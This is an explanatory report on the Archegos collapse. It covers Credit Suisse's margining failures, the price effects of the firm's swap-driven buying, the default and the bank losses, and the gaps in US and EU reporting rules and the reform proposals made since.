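From the autumn of 2020, Credit Suisse required more margin on many of Archegos's new swaps and refused some trades, but it did not change the margin on existing swaps. The head of the unit responsible later said that Archegos would have seen such a change as reopening an agreed deal. By 23 March 2021, the average margin on Archegos's swaps with the bank had reached only about 9.4 percent.

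### What happens to the margin on a $100 million swap

Suppose a client opens a $100 million swap at Credit Suisse's rate and posts $7.5 million of initial margin. If the shares rise 80 percent, the position is worth $180 million, but the initial margin is still $7.5 million, which covers 4.2 percent of it.

The client has also gained $80 million, which the bank owes it in variation margin. If the client withdraws the money and posts all of it as initial margin at 7.5 percent, it can open about $1.07 billion of new swaps without adding any money of its own.

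If the shares now fall 27 percent, roughly what two of Archegos's stocks lost on 26 March 2021, the client loses $48.6 million on the original swap alone. It could easily pay this if it had kept its $80 million in cash. If it has posted that cash elsewhere, it may not be able to pay, and the bank then has $7.5 million of margin to cover the loss.

The margin rate and the margining method both affect the result. The table shows the same calculation for a bank that charges 20 percent margin, with and without recalculation.

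| $ million | 7.5%, static | 20%, static | 20%, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial margin at the start | 7.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Initial margin after the 80% rise | 7.5 | 20 | 36 |
| Cash the client can withdraw | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| New swaps that cash supports at the same rate | 1,067 | 400 | 320 |
| Loss on the original swap from a 27% fall | 48.6 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| Bank's loss if the client cannot pay | 41.1 | 28.6 | 12.6 |

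Even with dynamic margining at 20 percent, the bank loses money because the price falls by more than the margin before the bank can sell. But dynamic margining leaves the client with much less cash for new swaps. With static margin at 7.5 percent, a client that reinvests everything ends up with positions of about $1.25 billion and margin of $87.5 million, so a fall of about 7 percent across the portfolio uses up the margin.

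Archegos did not go quite that far. In February 2021 it told Credit Suisse that it had $6.6 billion in cash and excess margin. Its other brokers also seem to have required margin of 15 to 20 percent, so $80 million would support $400 million to $533 million of new swaps. But Archegos did move in that direction, and Credit Suisse paid it nearly $1.13 billion of variation margin between October and December 2020 alone.

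In February 2021, Credit Suisse held about $1 billion of initial margin on Archegos's swaps. Its engineers calculated that the dynamic rules it already applied to Archegos's ordinary shareholdings would have required $4 billion. In 2020, engineers had also proposed a smaller fix, a $150,000 software change that would have recalculated margin on bullet swaps as prices moved, but nobody funded it. The Risk.net article *Archegos report details margin failings at Credit Suisse* suggests that dynamic margining and the software change could have saved the bank $3 billion.

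The special committee declined to estimate how much a different course would have saved. That caution seems right, because Archegos would have had to agree to either change and could have moved its swaps to a competitor. If it had stayed and paid the $3 billion, it would have had that much less to meet other banks' margin calls and might have defaulted sooner.

### How Archegos's own buying raised prices

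When Archegos opened a long swap, the bank on the other side generally bought the shares as a hedge. A large enough purchase raised the share price and the value of the swaps Archegos already held, and the banks paid out that gain in cash. Archegos could post the cash as initial margin on further swaps, which led the banks to buy more shares.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Hwang and Archegos with fraud in April 2022. It alleged that Hwang often entered into swaps with no economic purpose except to drive up prices, and that other investors then bought at inflated prices. The International Business Times account of the charges describes a cycle in which Archegos lied to banks to get more credit, then used that credit to trade more. Although intent matters in court, buying on this scale would have raised the companies' share prices whatever the investor's motive.

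According to Business Insider, the SEC put Archegos's peak exposure to GSX Techedu, a Chinese education company, at 101 million shares worth $8.5 billion, or 70 percent of the company. Archegos's stake in one class of shares in the broadcaster Discovery was over 60 percent. The SEC's complaint also quotes a message that reads "It is a sign of me buying", followed by a laughing emoji.

ESMA used European banks' trade records to trace how one Archegos position grew. It could not name the company for legal reasons, so it called the shares stock A. Archegos opened its first swap on stock A in August 2020 and had increased the position tenfold by late January 2021. By 17 March the position was four times its January size, and the share price had risen 80 percent in about a month and a half.

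ESMA thinks Archegos's buying probably drove the rise in share prices. The timing fits, but because the prices and Archegos's positions grew together, timing alone can't establish how much of the rise Archegos caused. ESMA also cites the American charging documents for this judgement, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The size of the holdings is better evidence, because when one investor accounts for more than half of a company's shares, few others can have had as much influence on the price.

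The resulting wealth existed mainly on paper. FX News Group's *SEC amends complaint against Archegos, Bill Hwang* reports the SEC's later estimate that Archegos's assets grew from about $4 billion to over $36 billion in just under six months. That valuation applied the latest market price to every share in the portfolio. To turn it into cash, Archegos would have needed other investors to buy the shares at prices its own purchases had helped set.

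### Cash paid out in March 2021

By 8 March 2021 Archegos had about $20 billion of gross exposure through swaps at Credit Suisse, compared with $5 billion for the bank's next-largest swap client. In late February the bank had proposed dynamic margining to Archegos, on easier terms than the bank's existing prime brokerage rules. The proposal would have required Archegos to post about $1.3 billion more immediately, and Archegos kept putting off a reply.

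While the proposal waited, Archegos withdrew the excess margin that its gains had built up.

| Date | Paid to Archegos ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 11 March | 740 |
| 12 March | 650 |
| 15 March | 200 |
| 16 March | 76 |
| 17 March | 145 |
| 18 March | 230 |
| 19 March | 400 |
| Total | 2,441 |

Credit Suisse had no right to refuse these payments, but it could have demanded more initial margin on three days' notice, which would have let it keep much of the money. It was afraid of losing the client. The staff who approved the payments were reassured by the $500 million or more of excess margin that Archegos left behind each time, though a single day's price movement could wipe out that amount.

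The bank also kept adding exposure. From 12 March until the default, it allowed Archegos $1.48 billion of new net long positions, although it now collected an average margin of 21.2 percent on them. On 12 March its staff extended more than $13 billion of existing swaps by two years, apparently by mistake and mostly at the old 7.5 percent margin. The special committee concluded that this error did not change the outcome. The swaps would otherwise have run until 29 March, after Archegos had defaulted.

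### The week of 22 March

ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest position, announced on Monday 22 March that it would sell $2 billion of ordinary shares and $1 billion of preferred shares. Its share price had risen steeply, so it was a natural time to raise money, but investors showed little interest. The shares fell 6.7 percent that day and kept falling through the week.

On Tuesday Archegos still had $606 million of excess margin at Credit Suisse. By Wednesday that excess was gone, and the bank asked for another $177 million, which Archegos paid. The same day Tencent Music, another of its large holdings, fell about 20 percent. Credit Suisse calculated that its next margin call would be about $2.7 billion and telephoned Archegos that evening. Archegos said it could not pay Credit Suisse or any of its other prime brokers, though it still put its capital at $20 billion. Much of that capital must have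 been margin already posted and gains on shares that were now falling, neither of which could meet a call the next morning.

Credit Suisse's final demands on Thursday 25 March came to more than $2.8 billion. Archegos said that margin calls from other prime brokers had used up the $6 billion to $7 billion of cash it held in reserve. It had begun to sell, but slowly, to avoid alarming the market.

That evening Archegos spoke to its prime brokers together and said it had $120 billion of gross exposure ($70 billion long and $50 billion short) and only $9 billion to $10 billion of equity left. It had lost about half its capital in a day. It asked for a standstill, in which no bank would declare a default while Archegos sold its positions gradually.

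The banks refused a standstill, though it might well have reduced their combined losses, since a slower sale would have put less pressure on prices. But if the long positions had fallen about another 14 percent, with no gain on the shorts, Archegos's remaining equity would have been wiped out and the banks would have borne every further loss. Each bank would also have had to trust the others not to sell first. Credit Suisse was open to some kind of managed sale but emailed its termination notice that night, effective Friday 26 March.

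### Why the market could not absorb the sales

Once a swap ended, the bank no longer needed the shares it had bought to hedge it. Several banks therefore sold the same few stocks at the same time, when the investor whose swaps had led them to buy those shares had already left the market.

Some of the largest Archegos positions at Credit Suisse alone equalled three to seven days of all trading in the stock. A bank cannot sell that much stock in a week without driving the price down. Credit Suisse tried to keep its ordinary trading on 26 March within 2 or 3 percent of average daily volume. At 3 percent, selling a holding equal to three days' volume takes 100 trading days.

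The quicker method is a block sale, in which a bank finds buyers for a very large holding in one transaction, normally at a discount. Goldman Sachs organised several on 26 March and invited Credit Suisse, which sold Baidu, Tencent and Vipshop shares in three of them. That day Credit Suisse sold just over $3 billion of its gross exposure of about $17 billion, including about $1.27 billion through the block sales. Two Archegos stocks fell more than 27 percent on the day.

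The $50 billion of short positions did little to help. They would have paid off in a general market fall, but ESMA describes markets at the time as calm.

The prime brokers talked again on Saturday 27 March. They considered sending their positions to an independent third party, which would have told each bank how much of their shared stocks it could sell. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Deutsche Bank decided against it. Credit Suisse, UBS and Nomura signed an agreement among themselves on Sunday. Under that agreement, Credit Suisse sold about $3 billion of shares on 5 April and $2.2 billion on 14 April, and by 22 April it had disposed of 97 percent of its exposure.

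### Losses by bank

The losses that banks had reported by April 2021 came to about $10.5 billion.

| Bank | Reported loss ($ billion) | Response to the shared sale |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | 5.5 | Joined |
| Nomura | 2.9 | Joined |
| Morgan Stanley | 0.9 | Declined |
| UBS | 0.9 | Joined |
| MUFG | 0.3 | Not recorded |
| Goldman Sachs | Immaterial | Declined |
| Deutsche Bank | Immaterial | Declined |
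| Wells Fargo | Immaterial | Not recorded |

The dollar figures are ESMA's. Credit Suisse gives about $1 billion for Morgan Stanley, which is probably rounded, and $774 million for UBS, which differs from ESMA's figure by too much for rounding alone to explain. UBS may have reported its loss in stages.

Banks that sold early did better than those that sold later, because the early sales lowered the price. Suppose two banks each hold $1 billion of the same stock, with $150 million of initial margin. One sells quickly at 10 percent below the last price at which the client settled with the banks, and the margin covers its $100 million loss. Its selling helps push the stock down further, and the other bank sells at 35 percent below that last settled price. The second bank loses $350 million, which is $200 million more than its margin.

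ESMA also found that slower sellers lost more, but speed does not fully explain the losses. Credit Suisse believed it was among the first to send a termination notice, and it began selling on the same Friday as Goldman Sachs. But it had a great deal to sell and unusually little margin. On 23 March its gross exposure to Archegos was $27 billion and its margin averaged 9.6 percent, or roughly $2.6 billion. Archegos had told Credit Suisse in October that the bank was the only one of its prime brokers that neither margined the swaps dynamically nor combined them with the ordinary holdings. A bank with 20 percent margin could have sold at the same prices and lost far less.

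The three banks in the shared sale lost $9.3 billion of the $10.5 billion total. A bank that had already sold most of its shares on Friday had little reason to join on Sunday, so cooperation may not have caused the losses. Morgan Stanley stayed out and still lost about $0.9 billion.

Credit Suisse earned about $16 million from Archegos in 2020 and expected $40 million in 2021. Even at $40 million a year, the bank would have needed more than 130 years of revenue from Archegos to cover its loss.

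### Reconciling the exposure and leverage figures

Published accounts put Archegos's exposure at $120 billion or $160 billion, and its leverage at between about four and more than twelve times its capital. The figures differ mostly because they refer to different dates.

Crowdfund Insider's *Archegos “Propped Up a $36 Billion House of Cards”* reports the SEC's estimate that Archegos's exposure peaked at $160 billion in March 2021, when the firm was worth more than $36 billion. Archegos gave its brokers the $120 billion figure on the evening of 25 March, after prices had fallen and some selling had begun.

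| Date | Gross exposure | Archegos's capital | Exposure divided by capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | $10 billion | $1.5 billion | 6.7 |
| Credit review, January 2021 | About $49 billion, implied | $8.1 billion | About 6 |
| Peak, March 2021 | $160 billion | $36 billion | 4.4 |
| Evening of 25 March 2021 | $120 billion | $9–10 billion | 12–13 |

ESMA gives no date for its leverage figure of "around six times its capital", but it matches the figures for 2020 and early 2021. Leverage was lower at the peak, even though exposure had grown sixteenfold in a year, because rising prices had increased Archegos's capital by a larger proportion than its exposure. When prices fell, exposure dropped by a quarter and capital by almost three-quarters between the peak and the evening of 25 March, so leverage nearly tripled without any new borrowing.

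How risky Archegos looked also depended on whether exposure was measured gross or net. Net exposure, the long positions minus the short ones, was $20 billion on 25 March, only about twice the remaining capital. In February Archegos had told Credit Suisse that its gross leverage was down to 4.73 and its net leverage to 1.62, which reassured the bank's credit staff. Net exposure is a reasonable guide to losses when the whole market falls. But Archegos held a few large stocks hedged with broad indexes, so its long positions alone were more informative, and on 25 March they were more than seven times capital.

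These ratios don't describe the terms at a single bank, where initial margin of 7.5 percent lets a client hold positions worth about 13 times the collateral it posts. The 9.6 percent margin that Credit Suisse held on 23 March works out to just over 10 times. Archegos's overall leverage had been lower because it also had billions of dollars in unposted cash, until its other prime brokers called for that cash that week.

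## Archegos: which reports it did not have to file, then and now

Archegos had more than $36 billion of capital at its peak, yet it seems to have made almost no public filings. *Family Office Regulation in Light of the Archegos Fallout* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) cites reports that it never filed either of the main American forms that reveal who owns a company's shares. Some rules did not apply to Archegos because it was a family office, and others did not apply because it used swaps. American reporting of single-stock swaps had not yet begun. Archegos probably should have filed at least one form, though.

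### How Tiger Asia became a family office

Bill Hwang's earlier firm, Tiger Asia, ran two hedge funds for outside investors from 2001. In December 2008 and January 2009, after it had promised not to trade on the information, bankers told it in confidence about three upcoming sales of shares in Chinese banks. It sold the shares short before each sale, then covered its short positions with discounted shares bought in the sale. The SEC's *Hedge Fund Manager to Pay $44 Million for Illegal Trading* (2012) puts the illegal profit at $16.2 million. The SEC also alleged that Tiger Asia had tried to push down the month-end prices of stocks it was betting against, which raised its management fees by about $496,000.

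Tiger Asia seems to have become a family office before its guilty plea and the settlement, both of which came in December 2012. Benner (2012), in *In Tiger’s demise, a small break for investors*, reported in mid-August that Hwang had decided to close the hedge fund because of the insider trading investigation. According to the Securities and Futures Commission's *Market Misconduct Tribunal bans Tiger Asia and Bill Hwang from trading securities* (2014), the firm had been a family office, under the name Archegos, since August 2012. The usual account places the conversion after the plea and settlement, as does the SEC's *Complaint* (2022) against Archegos, which dates it to "approximately 2013".

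The Hong Kong regulator had started proceedings in 2009, well before either event, and investors had been leaving. Benner puts Tiger Asia's assets at about $3 billion at their peak in 2010 and $1.2 billion by August 2012. Hong Kong's Market Misconduct Tribunal put them at $4.7 billion at the end of 2008, above Benner's peak, and concluded that bad publicity had led investors to withdraw their money and forced the funds to close.

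The timing of Tiger Asia's conversion gives some reason to suspect that Hwang also wanted to avoid regulation, but one of its management companies seems to have registered first. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American reform law of 2010, ended an exemption for advisers with fewer than 15 clients. Proskauer's *SEC Releases Final Rule Exempting Family Offices* gives 30 March 2012 as the deadline for those advisers to register, unless they qualified for another exemption. Tiger Asia converted less than five months later. The SEC's *Complaint* (2012) describes its management companies as unregistered in 2008 and 2009, while the SEC's *In the Matter of Sung Kook Hwang* (2013) calls one of them a registered adviser. That company had evidently registered in between, perhaps to meet the deadline. If Hwang had wanted to escape registration, he could have converted without registering first.

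Murphy (2022), in *The Failure of Archegos Capital Management and the Modern Family Office Industry*, argues that hedge fund managers converted to family offices to avoid Dodd-Frank's reporting requirements. Stanley Druckenmiller and Carl Icahn had returned outside money, and a lawyer quoted by Benner explained that some very rich managers find regulators more of a burden than clients are worth. Murphy presents Hwang as perhaps the best example, but Hwang is a rather poor one because he was losing his clients anyway.

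Archegos's lighter reporting was therefore mostly a by-product of Hwang's legal trouble. In January 2013 the SEC barred him from working with any broker, dealer or investment adviser, and allowed him to reapply after five years. He could still run a family office, because American law does not count one as an investment adviser. After the SEC lifted the bar in April 2020, Hwang had more choice, but Archegos remained a family office, perhaps partly for privacy.

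### Registration and the family office rule

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires most firms that give investment advice for pay to register with the SEC. They file a form describing their business, owners, clients, employees, disciplinary record and any private funds they advise. Before Dodd-Frank, family offices avoided registering by using the small-adviser exemption or getting an individual order from the SEC.

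Dodd-Frank required the SEC to exclude family offices by rule instead. The SEC's *Family Offices* (2011) did so from 29 August 2011. To qualify, a firm must advise only "family clients", be wholly owned by family clients, be controlled solely by family members, and not present itself to the public as an adviser. Family clients include the firm's own executives as well as family trusts and charities, so people outside the family can have money at stake. At Archegos, three senior employees had deferred much of their pay, and the amount they would receive depended on the firm's performance.

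The SEC accepts in its 2022 complaint that Archegos was exempt. The exemption has no limit on size or leverage, so a firm with $36 billion and heavy bank financing qualifies just as one with $200 million in bonds does.

In 2010, a Senate committee wanted large hedge funds and private equity funds to register so that regulators could assess systemic risk. It left out family offices because, it said, the Act was not meant to regulate dealings among relatives and registration would intrude on their privacy. The committee did not apply its systemic-risk reasoning to family offices, although they can hold the same portfolios as the funds.

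Exclusion also meant that Archegos did not file Form PF, on which registered advisers to private funds confidentially report their borrowing and exposures. A registered hedge fund adviser of its size would have filed within 60 days of each quarter's end. According to the SEC, Archegos had about $54 billion of gross exposure on $7.7 billion of capital on 1 January 2021. Regulators would have received those numbers around 1 March and might have noticed that exposure was seven times capital. By 22 March, the exposure had about tripled. The next filing would have been due in late May, two months after the default.

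The SEC has not narrowed the family office rule since.

### Large shareholdings

An investor who acquires more than 5 percent of a class of a company's voting shares must file Schedule 13D, a public form giving the investor's name, the size of the holding and its purpose. Some investors, typically passive ones, may file the shorter Schedule 13G. Both forms depend on "beneficial ownership", which broadly means the power to vote or sell the shares, or a right to acquire them soon. A cash-settled total return swap gives the client none of these rights, so Archegos could take on the gains and losses on half of a company's shares without beneficially owning any of them.

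The SEC alleges that Archegos did this on purpose. When its shareholding in a company approached 5 percent, it generally stopped buying shares and used swaps instead. Scott Becker, its chief risk officer, sent Hwang and others a daily report comparing each shareholding with the number of shares the company had outstanding.

Archegos also had other reasons to use swaps. From 2019, Credit Suisse required less margin on them than on ordinary shares, so heavy use of swaps does not by itself prove that Archegos was avoiding disclosure. A switch to swaps close to the 5 percent threshold is much better evidence, because the published account of the bank's margin terms shows no change at that point, and a firm indifferent to the threshold would have little need for a daily report on it.

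These remain allegations in a civil complaint. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in a separate criminal case in 2024, but that case concerned lying to banks and trading to move prices. The SEC did not charge anyone in its complaint with breaking the 5 percent rule. It could have tried, because an existing rule treats an investor as the owner of shares if it uses a contract as part of a plan to evade these filings.

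The complaint has enough figures to estimate what the filings would have shown if swaps had counted. It gives Archegos's exposure to each stock, in shares, on several dates, and Archegos's estimate of the fraction of some companies that its exposure represented in late March 2021. Assuming each company's share count changed little between July 2020 and March 2021, these figures imply the following positions for July 2020.

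| Company | Exposure on 1 July 2020 (million shares) | Fraction of the company, 1 July 2020 | Fraction of the company, late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iQIYI | 67.2 | About 15% | Over 50% |
| GSX Techedu | 19.3 | About 13% | Over 70% |
| ViacomCBS | 49.3 | About 9% | Over 50% |
| Tencent Music | 59.0 | About 8% | Over 45% |

Archegos would have had to make public filings on all four companies almost nine months before it defaulted. Other investors and every bank selling it swaps would have known that Archegos was buying.

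In 2023 the SEC shortened the deadline for an initial Schedule 13D from ten days to five business days. It had also proposed to treat investors who used certain cash-settled derivatives to influence control of a company as owners of the underlying shares, but it issued guidance instead. That proposal excluded single-stock swaps, which the SEC planned to cover in a separate rule on large swap positions that it later abandoned. Swaps like those Archegos held still do not ordinarily count towards the 5 percent stake that triggers a filing.

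### Quarterly lists of shares

Form 13F has a much lower cutoff. Any institution with investment discretion over more than $100 million of certain securities, mainly shares traded on American exchanges, must list them each quarter. The lists are due 45 days after the quarter ends, and the SEC publishes them. The family office rule does not exempt firms from this filing, because Form 13F comes under a different statute.

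Archegos reportedly never filed a Form 13F in eight years. People in the industry told the New York Times that this was unusual for a family office of its size and that smaller ones routinely file. The form does not cover the swaps Archegos held, but Archegos also owned shares, and according to the SEC it bought shares in some companies until its stake neared 5 percent. At the start of 2021, 1 percent of ViacomCBS was worth about $200 million, twice the filing cutoff for an entire portfolio.

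It is hard to see how such a firm stayed below $100 million in shares. The law firm Day Pitney notes that family offices have historically kept their holdings private by asking the SEC for confidential treatment of their 13F reports. That could explain why nobody saw the holdings, but not why a firm would file no form. The SEC has not explained the missing filings, and its complaint does not charge Archegos over them. If the press reports are right, Archegos was probably required to file and nobody noticed that it hadn't, so the missing filings do not show a gap in the reporting rules.

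Even a complete set of 13F reports would have given a poor picture of Archegos's positions. On 1 January 2021, its exposure to ViacomCBS was equivalent to 185 million shares. It could have owned at most about 29 million shares within the 5 percent limit, so the form would have shown less than a sixth of the position. A reader in mid-February might well have taken Archegos for a medium-sized shareholder.

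The $100 million cutoff remains. In 2020 the SEC proposed raising it to $3.5 billion, which would have released most filers from filing, but did not adopt the change. Swaps are still not on the list of securities that filers must report.

### Reporting of swaps in the United States

Dodd-Frank also required swap trades to be reported to trade repositories, which are central databases open to regulators. It gave the CFTC oversight of swaps on broad indexes and the SEC oversight of "security-based swaps", including those on a single company's shares. The CFTC's reporting rules took effect within about three years of the 2010 law. The SEC's did not start until 8 November 2021, more than seven months after Archegos defaulted.

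When the CFTC sued Archegos, it asserted jurisdiction over the firm's short swaps on broad groups of stocks. The long swaps on single companies came under the SEC. In March 2021, American swap reporting therefore covered the short hedges but not the concentrated long bets that ruined the firm.

The research group CSFME notes in its account of the Archegos episode that the United States now requires transaction reporting. This is the most useful change since 2021, though the SEC had set the timetable before the default, so it was not a response to Archegos.

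Under the new rule, when a bank registered as a swap dealer trades with a family office, the bank must report the trade to a repository, whatever the client's legal form or size. The report includes the terms of the trade and the identities of both sides. The SEC can see all of this, while the public can see prices and sizes without the names. A bank looking at the public data therefore can't tell whether ten swaps on the same stock belong to ten clients or to one.

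### Family offices in the European Union

The EU's main law on hedge funds and similar vehicles requires their managers to seek authorisation or register, and to report to national regulators, including on leverage. It does not cover vehicles that invest a family's private wealth without raising money from outsiders. A revision that member states had to apply from April 2026 did not change this. European and American rules on the firm itself are therefore much alike.

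Since 2015, the EU has counted cash-settled swaps toward the 5 percent threshold at which investors must disclose their interest in a listed company, and some member states set lower thresholds. An investor with 3 percent in shares and 4 percent in swaps must therefore notify the company and its regulator, and the information becomes public within days. The duty applies to families and individuals as well as funds.

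The rule covers EU companies listed on the EU's regulated markets. Archegos's largest positions were in American and Chinese companies listed in New York, so the rule did not apply to them. If Archegos had built the same positions in companies listed in Frankfurt or Paris, it would have had to disclose them early. European banks did have to report their derivatives trades with Archegos, whatever the nationality of the underlying company.

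### The rules compared

| Rule | Why it did not reveal Archegos's positions in March 2021 | Position since | Who can read the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers Act registration | Family offices excluded | Unchanged | Public |
| Form PF | Required only of registered advisers | Family offices still do not file | Regulators |
| Schedules 13D and 13G | Cash-settled swaps did not count; shares stayed below 5% | Faster filing, but swaps still do not ordinarily count | Public |
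| Form 13F | Swaps not on the form; Archegos reportedly filed nothing for its shares | Unchanged | Public, after up to 45 days |
| US reporting of single-stock swaps | Not yet in force | Banks have reported since 8 November 2021 | SEC; public sees trades without names |
| EU fund managers' reports | Family vehicles excluded | Unchanged | National regulators |
| EU notices of large holdings | Main positions were not in EU companies | Swaps count, as they have since 2015 | Public |

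### What happened to the reform proposals

Lawmakers knew about the gap for swaps before Archegos failed. The Brokaw Act, a Senate bill of the 2017–18 Congress, would have required investors to disclose certain derivatives that gave them exposure to a company's shares, but it did not pass.

Rule 10B-1, which the SEC proposed on 15 December 2021, came closest to addressing the problem. It would have required anyone with a large position in security-based swaps to report it by the next business day, along with related holdings such as the shares themselves. For swaps on shares, the threshold was $300 million or 5 percent of the company's stock, whichever was lower. The reports would have named the investor and, as Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* explains, would have gone to the SEC and become public.

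Six of Archegos's ten largest stock positions in March 2021 already exceeded $750 million on 1 July 2020. Some of that exposure was in shares, but the rule would have counted the shares too once the swaps alone were large enough. Every prime broker could then have looked up what Archegos held elsewhere, without relying on Archegos to disclose it.

The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. *SEC Withdraws Gensler-Era Shareholder Proposal Rule* (Marcus, Tropp and colleagues, 2025) describes the notice of 12 June, which withdrew 14 proposals, as a broad reversal of the previous chair's programme. Free Writings & Perspectives (2025) lists position reporting for large security-based swaps among the withdrawn rules. Because the SEC dropped so many unrelated proposals together, the withdrawal is little evidence of whether this one would have worked. The SEC would have to propose a new rule to revive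 it. It did adopt a companion, Rule 9j-1, which prohibits fraud and manipulation in security-based swaps but requires no position reports.

A 2021 House bill would have limited the family office exclusion to firms managing no more than $750 million and required larger offices to file with the SEC. The Financial Services Committee approved the bill, but it did not become law. Archegos said it had about $500 million when it started, so the bill would not have covered it at first, but it had grown well past the limit by 2016.

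The CFTC sued Archegos and its chief financial officer, Patrick Halligan, for allegedly deceiving the firm's counterparties, but did not tighten its rules for family offices. It had loosened them in 2019 by exempting family offices from registering as operators of pooled derivatives funds. In 2020 it barred people with certain past offences from using similar exemptions, but did not apply the bar to family offices. CFTC commissioner Dan Berkovitz criticised both decisions a few days after Archegos collapsed.

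Campaigners focused on changing existing forms. Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of advocacy groups, wanted Form 13F to cover total return swaps and short positions and to be due more than once a quarter. Tyler Gellasch, a former SEC lawyer who heads the group Healthy Markets, argued for bringing family offices under the Advisers Act. Except through Form PF, his proposal would have produced more information about the firms than about their trades.

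In July 2025, the Financial Stability Board published recommendations on leverage in nonbank finance. It asked national authorities to monitor nonbank leverage, fill gaps in their data and, where they find a threat to stability, choose from measures such as higher margin requirements, limits on leverage and extra requirements for concentrated positions. It also wanted leveraged firms to give their lenders better information, and banks to manage the risk of client default more strictly. These last two proposals come closest to addressing what went wrong at Credit Suisse. The recommendations do not bind any country, and they add no filing duty for family offices unless a national authority writes one.

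### For and against the exemption

The Advisers Act mainly protects clients from advisers whose interests conflict with theirs, and a family office has no outside clients. Registration would also make details of the family's affairs public.

Ryan Harding and Elise McGee, two business lawyers writing in 2012, thought that the expense and disclosure made registration unattractive for most family offices. A consultant's estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service puts the number of American family offices in 2020 at 3,500, with total assets of more than $2.1 trillion, or about $600 million each. An industry group quoted by Murphy says their purpose is to preserve wealth through conservative investment. If that is true of most of them, requiring all family offices to register would impose costs on thousands of firms to reach the few that invest less conservatively.

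Archegos's losses, however, fell on its banks as well as on the family. Defenders of the exemption can fairly answer that the banks chose their client and set their own margin, so their shareholders should bear the result. This answer is weaker for other investors, who bought shares in companies such as ViacomCBS at prices that Archegos's buying had pushed up and could not see who was behind the demand. It is also incomplete for the banks, because shareholders do not always bear the whole cost of a bank's mistakes. Credit Suisse needed a state-backed takeover in 2023, although Archegos was only one of many causes.

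In 2014, Hwang's lawyers made a version of this argument to Hong Kong's Market Misconduct Tribunal, saying that he was no longer a threat to the market. The tribunal pointed out that nothing prevented him from using his own very large fortune there, and banned him from trading in Hong Kong for four years. Unlike the American bar, which dealt mainly with his access to clients, the Hong Kong ban covered trading with his own money, the activity that later caused the losses.

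Murphy also claims that family offices have changed because former hedge fund managers have brought riskier strategies with them. The evidence for this is thin. A UBS survey of 121 of the largest family offices found that around 70 percent had started in the previous two decades, but new firms are not necessarily leveraged. Murphy's claim is hard to check without leverage reports from family offices.

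Family offices have no outside clients, so it makes sense not to treat them as advisers, but that doesn't justify exempting them from reporting their leverage. If only offices above a set level of gross exposure had to file a confidential report, nearly all of the 3,500 offices would be spared and there would be little harm to privacy. The House bill's $750 million test was cruder because it would have covered large offices with no leverage and missed a smaller one with exposure ten times its capital.

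The objections to public reporting of swaps are more serious. Opponents argue that it would reveal trading strategies, so fewer investors would take on badly run companies or expose fraud. A short seller or activist may need time to build a position before others copy it or trade against it. European investors have had to disclose at 5 percent since 2015, which suggests that markets can tolerate disclosure, though the American proposal required faster reporting and could apply to smaller holdings. Critics also argue that traders can already see how much buying there is, even if they don't know who is doing it. That argument fails in the Archegos case, because each bank needed to know who was buying.

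### What a firm like Archegos would report now

Suppose a family office with $10 billion of capital owns 4.9 percent of a company listed in New York. It also has swaps on another 45 percent through ten banks and short positions on broad stock indexes.

It would not register as an adviser or file Form PF, and it would not file a Schedule 13D or 13G because its countable holding is below 5 percent. It would have to list the 4.9 percent on Form 13F. If it built the whole position in January, the public might not learn of the 4.9 percent until the middle of May. The other 45 percent would not appear on any public form.

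The ten banks would report the swaps to repositories. The SEC could identify the client in each report and add up the positions, which it could not do from American data in March 2021. The index swaps would go to repositories under the CFTC's rules, so an official who wanted to see the whole portfolio would need data from both agencies.

If the company were an EU company listed in Paris, the family office would have to disclose the combined position. In New York, the company's other shareholders would see at most the 4.9 percent. Each bank would see its own swaps and could ask the family office about the rest. Archegos's banks did ask, and the SEC alleges that Archegos lied to many of them about how large and concentrated its positions were.

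## Archegos: what banks and regulators could already see

In its 2022 study, ESMA argued that regulators could not identify the risks at Archegos because the firm itself had no duty to report. Yet the same study shows that regulators could have learned a lot from reports that banks had already filed. Credit Suisse, which lost the most, knew its own trades with Archegos in detail and had let the firm exceed its risk limits for most of a year. Neither the bank nor the European authorities had a reliable view of the whole portfolio, partly because Archegos lied to its banks.

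### Archegos in the European swap data

Under EMIR, the EU's main law on derivatives, firms report every derivatives trade to a trade repository, whoever their client is. After Archegos defaulted, ESMA searched these records and found hundreds of trades with it, reported by eight EU counterparties in six banking groups. ESMA used weekly snapshots of outstanding contracts and a log of changes to each one.

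The notional value of Archegos's swaps (the value of the underlying shares) rose by about 180 percent during 2020. Most of these trades were with banks in the United Kingdom, which stopped reporting under EMIR at the end of that year. Archegos's recorded exposure therefore dropped in early 2021 for a reason unrelated to its trading. At the counterparties that still reported, notional value rose by about 365 percent from mid-January to mid-March 2021. The two percentages cover different groups of banks, so multiplying them would be misleading. The later figure presumably excludes Credit Suisse, which recorded its Archegos swaps in a British subsidiary.

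By 26 February, a month before the default, Archegos's gross exposure to the remaining EU counterparties was 2.5 times its level at the end of 2020, and its net exposure was seven times as high. Five stocks made up 80 percent of the long positions. About three-quarters of the short positions were in two exchange-traded funds that tracked broad indexes, and the rest were in a few financial companies. ESMA's percentages imply that for every €100 of net exposure, Archegos had about €450 of long positions, including €360 in those five stocks, and about €350 of short positions. If the five stocks fell 10 percent and nothing else moved, Archegos would lose about €36 for every €100 of net exposure.

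ESMA believes that warning signs were visible two months before the default. The speed at which the positions grew was probably one such sign, but their size was less striking because the EU records showed only part of them. A week before the default, the reported swaps on one company, which ESMA calls stock A, came to a little over 3 percent of its freely traded shares. The SEC later found that Archegos had exposure to more than half the shares of five companies. If stock A was one of the five, the EU records covered only a small fraction of the position.

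ESMA also knew in hindsight which client to look for, while an official in January 2021 would have had to pick Archegos out from every other client in the database. The study does not test how many other clients had positions that grew as quickly but did not default. If a warning system had flagged hundreds of harmless funds along with Archegos, officials might well have ignored it. ESMA mentions no warning from any EU authority before the collapse.

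Swap records also can't show a client's leverage on their own, because they don't include the client's capital. ESMA took its figures for Archegos's capital from Credit Suisse's report. Archegos told Credit Suisse how much capital it had, but the bank could see only the trades on its own books, so it couldn't calculate Archegos's total leverage either.

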